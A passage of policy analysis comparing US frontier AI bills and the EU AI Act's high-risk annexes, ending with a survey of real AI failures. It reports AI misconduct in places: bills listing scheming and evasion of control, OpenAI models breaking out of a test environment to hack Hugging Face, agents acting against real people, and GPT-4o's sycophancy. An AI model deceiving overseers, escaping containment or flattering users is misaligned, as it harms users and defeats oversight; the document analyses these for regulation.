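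The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, uses a third procedure. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress became law, which requires the same votes and signature as an ordinary bill.

| | S.B. 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
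| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who proposes changes | Department of Technology, yearly | Under Secretary of Commerce, at least every two years | Secretary of Energy, at any time |
| Can that official raise it alone? | No | Yes | No |
| Can that official lower it alone? | No | No | No |
| Can that official change the list of dangers? | No | No | No |

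All three focus more on the number of operations than on the dangers. None of these officials could add a new kind of catastrophe to the list if one became possible.

### A list that includes scheming and jobs

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day S.B. 53 became law. The policy database AGORA, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), reproduces the text. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include:

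- loss of control
- a risk that an adversary of the United States turns the system into a weapon
- threats to critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming, meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities
- an attempt at any of these

None of these requires a minimum death toll or dollar amount, so the bill could cover most of the hypothetical cases that fall outside the FRONTIER Act, including the attacks on clinics and the leaked records.

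The list is so broad that testers would have to decide which failures matter, and the bill gives them little guidance. For example, "loss of control" includes any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes four sentences when asked for three, which every model does occasionally.

Harm to labour markets is even harder to test for. A tester can ask a model to break into a computer and see whether it succeeds, but no similar test shows whether a model will erode healthy labour markets, because that depends on how many employers buy it, what they use it for and what other models are available. The tester could measure how much of an accountant's work the model can do, but economists would still disagree about how many accountants will lose their jobs.

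The item also joins civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and", so a company could argue that an incident has to erode all three. The senators probably didn't intend this, but a developer facing a fine of at least $1 million a day would have good reason to make that argument.

The bill attaches a mild consequence to this long list. Developers must take part in the programme and hand over code, training data or model weights if the department asks. They may not release a system until they comply, but the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could still release a model that schemed in every test. New York City's audit law is similar, but employers must publish their results, whereas much of the federal testing would be classified.

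The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would cover behaviours "such as" self-replication and automated AI development, so it could include dangers that nobody had listed, but only as part of a report to Congress.

### The bills of late 2026

Two stronger federal bills appeared in December. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on the 2nd, and Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say the two bills and the revised FRONTIER Act have similar structures. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

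The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a model go on sale unless an official finds an imminent catastrophic risk. If a model shows a worrying ability that nobody has yet connected to 50 deaths, this difference could matter more than the exact list of dangers.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

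Unlike the dangers in S.B. 53, rapid growth in capabilities isn't a harm in itself, and a law can limit it without anyone predicting how many people will die. But it is also harder to say how much harm a given rate of growth does, and a limit would restrict useful models along with dangerous ones. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately.

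Jacobs described the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). When the outline came out on 19 November, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it singles out | Main duty or power |
|---|---|---|---|
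| S.B. 53 | In force in California | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, evading control, all above a minimum harm | Publish a safety framework; report incidents |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Law; takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027 | Close to S.B. 53 | Close to S.B. 53 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; sponsor has since revised it | July text: as S.B. 53, plus cyber weapons | July text: frameworks, audits and emergency orders |
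| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Advanced models as a class | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Includes the pace of capability growth and the level of human oversight | Government testing and safety standards |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Scheming, civil liberties and labour markets, among others; no minimum harm | Take part in federal testing |

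None of the federal bills is likely to become law soon in its present form. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced. The legislative tracker LegiScan's page *US HB9925* (2026) shows the July FRONTIER Act waiting in committee. Obernolte, the act's lead sponsor, has not joined the revised version, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

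### Why drafters keep the list short

Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. The short list in the July text does let a company's lawyers be fairly sure that a biased hiring tool isn't a catastrophic risk. But the invented cases suggest that a company can't easily tell what counts as a single incident, or when a risk becomes "material".

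Sponsors also want to limit the burden. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Rep. Scott Franklin, another sponsor, praised the bill for targeting only the handful of companies at the frontier. This is a better argument for the computing and financial thresholds than for a short list of dangers, because adding a fourth danger would give each company more work without covering more companies.

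Another reason is to deal with the worst harms first. CSIS found that frontier laws in the United States and abroad repeatedly ask for safety frameworks that cover "a set of severe harms". The case for this priority is that lawsuits can't remedy such harms afterwards, even when the expected deaths are no higher than from smaller accidents. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths comes to 100 expected deaths, the same as 100 separate accidents that each kill one person. With separate accidents, victims' families can sue, and the developer can pay them and fix the model after the first few cases. No developer could compensate the families of 100,000 people, and fixing the model would come too late to prevent the deaths. This argument depends on ordinary lawsuits working, so it is weaker where victims don't know that an AI harmed them, as rejected job applicants often don't.

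A short list also limits what officials can do. If "erosion of healthy labor markets" were enough for an emergency order, a Secretary of Commerce could suspend almost any model that automates office work, or threaten to do so for political reasons. Vague categories are tolerable in the Risk Evaluation Act partly because a bad result doesn't stop a release. A legislature could use a broad list for testing and a narrow one for suspending models. The July FRONTIER Act makes a limited version of this distinction by requiring reports of some incidents that would not justify an emergency order.

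FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, approves of licensing outside experts to judge developers' frameworks instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law, because capabilities and good practice change. That is a reason to keep test methods out of the statute, but it doesn't explain why the list of dangers should be so hard to change.

### What the critics want to change

Much of the criticism came in October, after Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft used the familiar limits of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It covered harm caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, but not by chemical or nuclear weapons. Under the draft, the government could block a model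 only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused the company of setting an acceptable body count. This objection is unfair to S.B. 53, which uses the same numbers to decide which risks a developer has to plan for and leaves harms below them as illegal as before. The objection has more force against a bill that uses the numbers to limit when the government may step in. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson had called the proposals sensible policies, but after the backlash the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

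Other critics want laws to name warning signs as well as disasters. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam called for adding language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, which he had co-sponsored in July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. The July text already lists evasion of control, but it only requires developers to plan for escapes that could cause enormous harm. A containment rule could apply to every escape, including those that hurt nobody.

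Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed monitoring how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, as another warning sign. Whitesides's office points out in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the public doesn't always see AI companies' most advanced systems. Warning signs are easier to observe than the chance of a future disaster, and they appear earlier. But they also produce more false alarms, since a model may be excellent at AI research and never harm anyone.

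The July FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from placing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* notes that this provision had already drawn opposition in an earlier draft. Sponsors wanted one national rule so that companies would not face a different list in each state, but if states can't add to the national list, only Congress can fill its gaps.

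That part of the argument has moved in the critics' favour. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". If one of these bills passed, California could still add manslaughter by an unsupervised AI or mass leaks of medical records to its own list, and companies would have to deal with differences between states.

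## Can the EU AI Act's annexes keep up with new uses?

Under the American frontier laws and bills, officials can mostly adjust thresholds but not add new dangers to the lists. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to its main list without a new law, so that list should be easier to update than New York City's or California's. The Commission has not yet used this power. In May 2026 it published its first review of the list, which identified several uses that the list doesn't clearly cover but proposed no additions. The EU closed one gap that year, on sexual deepfakes of real people, but had to pass a new law to do so.

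### What the three annexes do

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on toys, cars and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component in one, and an outside body must assess the product before it is sold. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans usually meets both conditions.

Annex III lists uses directly. Cabral's *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* sets out 25 of them in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Some entries are broad, such as analysing and filtering job applications. Others are narrow, such as the insurance entry, which covers life and health policies but not car or home policies.

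Annex XIII, which covers models rather than uses, helps the Commission decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the annex's criteria, such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its threshold but not lower it.

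| | Annex I | Annex III | Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Product-safety laws | 25 uses in eight areas | Criteria for judging a model |
| What it decides | Which AI in products is high-risk | Which other AI systems are high-risk | Which models pose a systemic risk |
| Who can change it | Parliament and Council, by a new law | Commission, within the eight areas | Commission |
| When the duties start | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

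### What a listing triggers

Developers of a listed system have many duties besides testing it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) summarises them. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, inform the organisations that use the system and provide for human oversight. They must also make sure the system is accurate, robust and secure, and enter it in an EU database. Public authorities, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

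The Act doesn't prescribe a formula for any of this and leaves most of the detail to technical standards bodies. Its duties can therefore cover failures that a specific test would miss. Developers must look for bias that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, which in employment includes discrimination by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. A tool that rejects everyone over fifty could pass New York City's audit, but a developer who follows the EU Act should find the problem. But as with California's safety frameworks, outsiders can't easily compare two developers' results.

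Developers also assess most of these systems themselves. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act, only the three biometric uses in Annex III can require an outside body to assess the system. For the other 22, the developer checks its own system and declares that it complies.

A developer can also argue that a listed system isn't high-risk. Under Article 6, a system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption might cover a program that converts résumés into a standard format, but not one that ranks applicants, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A developer that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, though the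 2026 regulation shortened the registration form.

The same regulation made it easier to test for bias using traits that employers rarely record. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when they could not detect or correct bias any other way. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. Using the permission is optional, and applicants may still choose not to disclose these traits.

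### A law about purposes meets models without one

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the purpose their developers intended. This works well for a résumé screener or an exam-marking program, but badly for a language model that can do both tasks and also write poems, since its developer may intend no particular use.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. According to Smuha, the spread of such systems led legislators to add duties for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Council and Parliament put these duties in a separate chapter. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, try to provoke failures, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

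The list of uses still depends on intended purpose. If an employer turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the employer becomes the "provider" under the Act and takes on the developer's duties. The original developer must help with documents and testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid much of the work by adding a sentence to its terms of use, even if it suspects that some customers will ignore the ban.

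### How the Commission can add a use

Article 7 of the Act sets two conditions for adding a use to Annex III. The use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of systems already listed. The Act doesn't specify whether to compare the use with the most dangerous listed system, the least dangerous or a typical one, so the Commission has some room to choose the comparison.

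artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, a page on a website that the Future of Life Institute runs, reproduces the criteria for judging risk. The Commission must consider how widely people use the system, how much harm it has done or could do, whether the people affected can avoid it, and whether they can reverse the result. It must also consider the system's benefits and how well other EU laws already deal with the risk.

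Software that screens tenants would probably meet most of these criteria. Someone who needs a home can't easily refuse to be screened, the landlord has more power, and by the time an applicant proves the software made a mistake, another tenant may have moved in. The Commission would still have to show that existing law doesn't offer enough protection.

The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if this doesn't reduce the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council can block any change during the three to six months they have to object. Either can also take away the Commission's power to make these changes.

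Adding a ninth area to Annex III would require a new law, as would adding to the practices that Article 5 bans.

| Possible addition | Does it fit an existing area? | Who could add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing home insurance | Probably, under essential services | Commission |
| Screening tenants | Probably, under essential services | Commission |
| Debt collection | Possibly, under essential services or justice | Commission, if it fits |
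| Emotional support from a chatbot | Probably not | Parliament and Council |
| A ban on any use | Not relevant | Parliament and Council |

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the uses listed in Annex III and the Act's bans every year. The first review of Annex III's eight areas is not due until 2 August 2028, and later ones are due every four years. New uses that fit no existing area therefore get the slowest review as well as the slowest procedure for adding them.

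### Did the delay of the high-risk rules also delay the power to update them?

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also postponed the rules for AI in products under Annex I from August 2027 to August 2028.

Read literally, the regulation also delays the Commission's power to update the list. It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 7, which contains that power, is in Section 1. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page gives the new dates for Article 7 too. Legislators exempted Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to write guidelines on what counts as high-risk, from the delay. They could have exempted Article 7 as well if they had wanted it to apply early.

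There are reasonable arguments for the opposite reading. The delay applies "as regards AI systems classified as high-risk", and a use that the Commission wants to add isn't yet classified as high-risk. In the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, the legislators justify the delay by the burden on companies, which has nothing to do with the Commission's own powers. They also kept 1 August 2024 as the start of the Commission's five-year power to add uses. It would be odd for that power to start more than three years before the Commission could use it, though this isn't conclusive, since laws sometimes contain odd clauses.

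The literal reading seems slightly stronger, but no court has ruled on it. If that reading is right, the Commission can't adopt an addition before 2 December 2027, and with three months for objections, the first new use would join the list around March 2028. The practical loss is smaller than that date suggests, because the high-risk duties are on hold until December 2027. Even if the Commission added tenant screening tomorrow, companies would have no such duties before then.

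A separate rule for older systems could matter more. A hiring tool that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its developer significantly changes the design, and the developer can keep selling identical copies. If public authorities are the intended users, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. So a company that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to release early and then avoid significant design changes, which is unlikely to make the product safer.

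### What the Commission's first review found

The European Commission published its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026. To prepare it, the Commission asked national governments for their views, ran a public consultation and searched a database of AI incidents.

Many governments saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. Two governments raised concerns about chatbots for self-help and therapy, personalised learning, and AI that helps authorities decide who may have a driving licence, a gun or explosives. The Commission found little evidence that personalised learning or AI for licensing decisions needed high-risk rules, but said it would keep monitoring the latter.

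The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society groups. Around 20% of respondents wanted to add to Annex III or extend it. Their suggestions included tenant screening, access to telecoms and utilities, other kinds of insurance, and debt collection. Slightly more than 10% wanted new bans.

These percentages probably understate the demand for change, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. If half the respondents skipped it, 20% of the total would be 40% of those who answered. But people who want a change are more likely to respond to a consultation, so neither figure measures what Europeans in general think.

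The Commission used the OECD's incident monitor, which recorded 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The Commission gave only rough shares, so the numbers in the last column are estimates.

| How the Commission sorted the incidents | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or covered well enough by other EU laws | Almost half | Under 1,900 |
| Probably covered by Annex I | About 10% | 380 |
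| Covered by transparency rules, or hypothetical | The remainder | Over 380 |
| Examined closely: related to banned practices | About 20% | 760 |
| Examined closely: within an area of Annex III | About 10% | 380 |

The roughly 380 incidents within an Annex III area are the best evidence on how well the list works. A substantial portion involved uses that are probably on the list, such as scanning résumés or flagging housing benefit recipients as possible fraudsters. But the Commission also found "a considerable number" that fell within an area without clearly matching any listed use. It gave no figure, so there could be 50 or 150 of these.

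Many of the unclear cases involved political disinformation, often with fake videos. Annex III lists AI systems *intended* to influence elections or voters. But a campaign might make a fake video of its opponent with an ordinary video generator, which its developer intended for uses such as advertisements and birthday greetings, not for influencing elections. The Commission said it would use guidelines to clarify whether the list covers some of these systems.

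The Commission deferred several other questions to guidelines. Guidelines are quicker than an amendment and may settle whether "recruitment" includes a particular tool, but they can't extend the entry on health insurance to home insurance. If the Commission interprets an entry too broadly, a company can challenge that interpretation in court.

Chatbots for emotional support show the limits of Annex III more clearly. The Commission concluded that most self-help chatbots match no listed use, although one that recognises emotions is already covered by Annex III. One that treats a medical condition may also count as a medical device, and the most harmful ones may break the ban on manipulation. The Commission promised to monitor self-help chatbots, along with AI companions, whose harms raise questions well beyond Annex III.

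### Did the Commission have good reason to wait?

The Commission proposed no change to Annex III, mainly because it lacked experience with the high-risk rules. The rules did not yet apply, and the Commission's guidelines on them were unfinished. Most of the governments it consulted agreed that a change would be premature.

Some kinds of experience with the Act would help in deciding whether to add uses to its annexes. National authorities may read the existing entries broadly, which would remove some apparent gaps. Regulators may also learn that the duties cost more, or prevent less harm, than legislators expected, in which case adding uses would be a mistake.

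But even long experience with the high-risk rules will reveal little about a chatbot they don't cover, because its developer won't write a risk assessment or register anything under them. The postponement also prolongs this reason for waiting. Because the rules start in December 2027, the Commission could give much the same answer in its next two reviews.

The incident data aren't strong enough to settle the matter either way. The OECD's monitor uses AI to collect reports from around the world, mostly from the news, and the Commission acknowledged that they are incomplete, unverified and often too brief to classify. Dramatic failures get more news coverage. A fake video of a politician makes headlines on the day it appears, but a tenant wrongly rejected by an algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was involved. The Commission found no incidents with AI for independent learning, but that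 is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because an app that teaches a child fractions badly is unlikely to make the news.

The data also ended almost a year before the Commission published the review, and AI agents that act on their own became much more common in that time. A yearly review using data that old can describe gaps people have already noticed, but it is unlikely to find many new ones.

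Article 7 lets the Commission act before harm is proven, because its criteria include "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm, which reports and documented allegations can demonstrate. The Commission could probably have made a case for tenant screening on that basis if Article 7 had applied. Waiting was defensible where the evidence was thin, but a lack of experience would have been a poor reason to leave a well-documented gap open.

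### Sexual deepfakes of real people

One gap that became well documented involves "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic picture of them naked. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. The Commission concluded that these bans don't cover nudify apps, because the app doesn't manipulate the person in the picture into doing anything, and that person may not even know the picture exists.

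The Commission couldn't have fixed this under Article 7. Making sexual images fits none of the eight high-risk areas, and listing the apps as high-risk would have meant regulating them when most people wanted them banned.

Sexual deepfakes, including some of children, were already among the incidents recorded up to 31 May 2025, and several respondents raised them in the consultation that closed on 18 July. On 19 November the Commission presented the proposal that became the 2026 regulation (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). The proposal aimed to simplify and delay rules and contained no ban on nudify apps.

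From late December 2025 into January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok often did so in public replies. Some of the pictures were of children. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

By late February, national governments were discussing adding a ban to the simplification proposal. Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the European Parliament, Michael McNamara, an Irish member who was steering the proposal, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

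The remaining steps took less than seven months:

- **7 May 2026:** negotiators reached a provisional agreement, the date given in Tech Jack Solutions' *EU AI Act Omnibus Delay*.
- **16 June:** Parliament approved the text, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced. The Council followed on 29 June.
- **8 July:** the two institutions signed the regulation. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.
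- **2 December:** the ban began to apply, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed.

The Commission's yearly review identified the same problem, but too late to affect the result. It came out on 20 May, thirteen days after the provisional agreement, and described sexual deepfakes as a "potential regulatory gap" to analyse further, although negotiators had already agreed to close that gap.

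The Commission left the ban out of its November proposal, although it already had the evidence from 2025. Three months later, governments were discussing one. The Grok scandal is the most obvious explanation, though the 2025 evidence might have led to a ban eventually. The regulation's recitals cite the "widespread use" of such systems and don't mention Grok.

The EU was also lucky with the timing, because a simplification proposal that would amend the Act was already under negotiation. Cabral notes that even a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half. Without the simplification proposal, the Commission would have had to start from the beginning, and a ban by December 2026 would have been very unlikely. The regulation that banned nudify apps also delayed the high-risk rules for developers of hiring and credit-scoring tools by sixteen months.

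### What the ban covers

The new ban depends less on intended purpose than Annex III does. It covers apps made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks the ban only if they set out to make such material.

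A developer of an image generator therefore has good reason to test it. Suppose its filters stop 99% of attempts to undress someone. Ten pictures then get through if people make a thousand attempts a month, and 100,000 if they make ten million. The regulation names this harm but doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Its standard is that safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and that developers should fix the failures people report. The recitals also protect legitimate testing for child abuse material where national law allows it, since a tester might otherwise commit a crime by checking whether the safeguards work.

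The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026), so developers have to comply before they know exactly how the Commission interprets the ban.

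Some of the pictures that caused the scandal may still be legal under the Act. The ban on images of adults covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The recitals expressly leave out partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, which would include many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis. A broader ban might have caught clothing shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually. But an app whose pictures fall just outside the ban can still humiliate people, and widening the ban would take another law.

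### Changes to Annex I

The 2026 regulation also changed which AI in products the Act covers. It moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, to Section B, where they apply through separate product safety laws. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets that deadline, people who work beside robots should lose little protection.

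The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. Lists like these can shrink as well as grow. Companies that pay for compliance have more reason to ask for a change than people who don't know that a list protects them.

A new Annex XIV sorts AI systems into types, so that each outside assessment body can show which types it is competent to assess. Its last code covers emerging technologies that fit no other code, "including Agentic AI". Legislators did not include a similar catch-all in the list used to determine which AI systems are high-risk.

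### Would a general test of risk work better than a list?

Cabral would largely replace the list with a test. Each developer would assess the risk its system poses to people's rights, perhaps with a version of the fundamental rights assessment already in the Act. If the risk were high enough, the high-risk rules would apply whatever the system's use. Systems with uses now listed in Annex III would still be presumed high-risk unless the developer could show that they met one of the existing exemptions.

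The main attraction is that a dangerous system in a ninth area would be covered without a new law. A company that sold an emotional-support chatbot to lonely teenagers would have to consider whether it could harm them, and would find it hard to conclude that it could not. Developers also tend to know about a new risk before legislators do. And a company whose system was close to the risk threshold could add safeguards to get below it, whereas under a list it gains nothing from making an unlisted system safer.

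Cabral argues that a general test would benefit businesses too. Suppose a company spends four years developing a product that isn't on the list. Now, a scandal in the third year could lead to rules that nobody predicted, as happened to developers of general-purpose models between 2021 and 2024. With a general test, the company could assess the product in the first year and plan accordingly.

Lists are useful because people can know in advance what the law requires of them. Suppose the law used a general test instead, and two companies sold nearly identical tenant-screening software. One decides that its product is high-risk and pays for documentation, logs and human oversight, while the other decides that its product isn't and charges less. Both may have decided honestly, but the cautious company loses customers until a regulator intervenes. If tenant screening were on a list, both companies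 would have little doubt that their products were high-risk.

A definition that leaves room for judgment also lets developers decide in their own favour whether it covers their products. Cabral replies that good enforcement and cooperation with regulators would reduce this problem. New York City's experience suggests that it could be serious, since most employers who answered researchers' letters said that the audit law didn't apply to them. To prove a company wrong, a regulator would have to examine each product, whereas with a list it can often just read the advertising.

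A general test would also cost the makers of harmless products money. Suppose there are 10,000 unlisted AI products in Europe, of which 100 are dangerous, and a proper assessment costs €5,000. Even if every assessment were correct, companies would spend €50 million to identify the dangerous ones, or €500,000 per dangerous product. That would be well worth it if each dangerous product would otherwise do several million euros of harm, but not if most would do very little. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, though a short first questionnaire could rule out most spell-checkers cheaply.

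However, a list gives legal certainty only if its entries are clear and its dates hold, and the EU's list has not fully met either condition. The regulation that delayed the high-risk rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III were due to apply. This late change favoured companies that had gambled on a delay over those that had prepared on time and so spent money earlier than they needed to. In May the Commission was still drafting its guidelines on what the entries mean.

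Cabral's presumption also answers part of the objection. The legal status of hiring tools and credit scoring would be as certain as it is now, and only unlisted systems would need a judgment. The Act already lets developers make a similar judgment when they argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, which can in practice take the system off the list. But no assessment can add a system to the list, however serious the risk it finds.

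The presumption backed by a general test seems better than the present list for protecting people, provided regulators have enough staff to check the assessments. Without that staff, it would probably produce many unchecked assessments that find the product acceptable. The two options are closer for businesses, and which is better for them depends on how often the EU would otherwise introduce new rules unexpectedly.

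Cabral doesn't recommend changing the Act immediately, because another amendment so soon would create the uncertainty that the test is meant to reduce. The review of the eight areas, due by 2 August 2028, would be a better time. By then the rules for Annex III will have applied for only eight months, so the Commission may again conclude that it has too little experience. The next review is due in 2032.

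## Have real AI failures fallen outside the legal lists?

Some AI failures have fallen outside the legal lists, but in several of the best-known cases the law listed the danger and fell short for another reason. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California's S.B. 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but a state official said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

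A law can miss a danger because the danger isn't on its list, because the harm falls below the law's minimum, or because the tests for it are poor. Only the first is a failure of the categories. A longer list won't fix bad tests or a harm threshold that is too high.

| Case | Was S.B. 53 in force? | Does a list name the danger? | Would a required evaluation have shown it? | What revealed it? | Problem |
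|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users, April 2025 | No | No | No | Use after release | Missing from the list |
| Companion chatbots and suicide, from 2024 | No | No | No | Families and their lawsuits | Missing from the list |
| AI finds weaknesses in cryptography, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Only if the developer chose such a test | Developers' own tests | Partly missing |
| OpenAI models hack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Security teams | Below the minimum harm; badly tested |
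| AI agents act against real people in a UK government test, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Security monitoring | Below the minimum harm; badly tested |
| Teams of agents neglect safety, November 2026 | Yes, but this was an experiment | Not S.B. 53; probably the EU's Annex I | Yes, if it tested the finished product | Researchers | Depends on the list |
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer chose a good test | Tests | None |

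S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it can only be applied hypothetically to the two older cases. The same is true of applying the FRONTIER Act, which Congress hasn't passed, or the EU's high-risk rules, which don't apply yet, to any case. The EU's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, but they are too broad to show how well a list works.

These cases are all well known, and it's easy to see in hindsight which test would have helped, so we can't use them to estimate what share of serious failures S.B. 53 would catch. That would require a fairly complete record of failures, including those that companies kept quiet about. The European Commission's incident review started from a large database, but the database was compiled mostly from news reports.

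### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

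Before its release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go ahead.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI thinks the sycophancy may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

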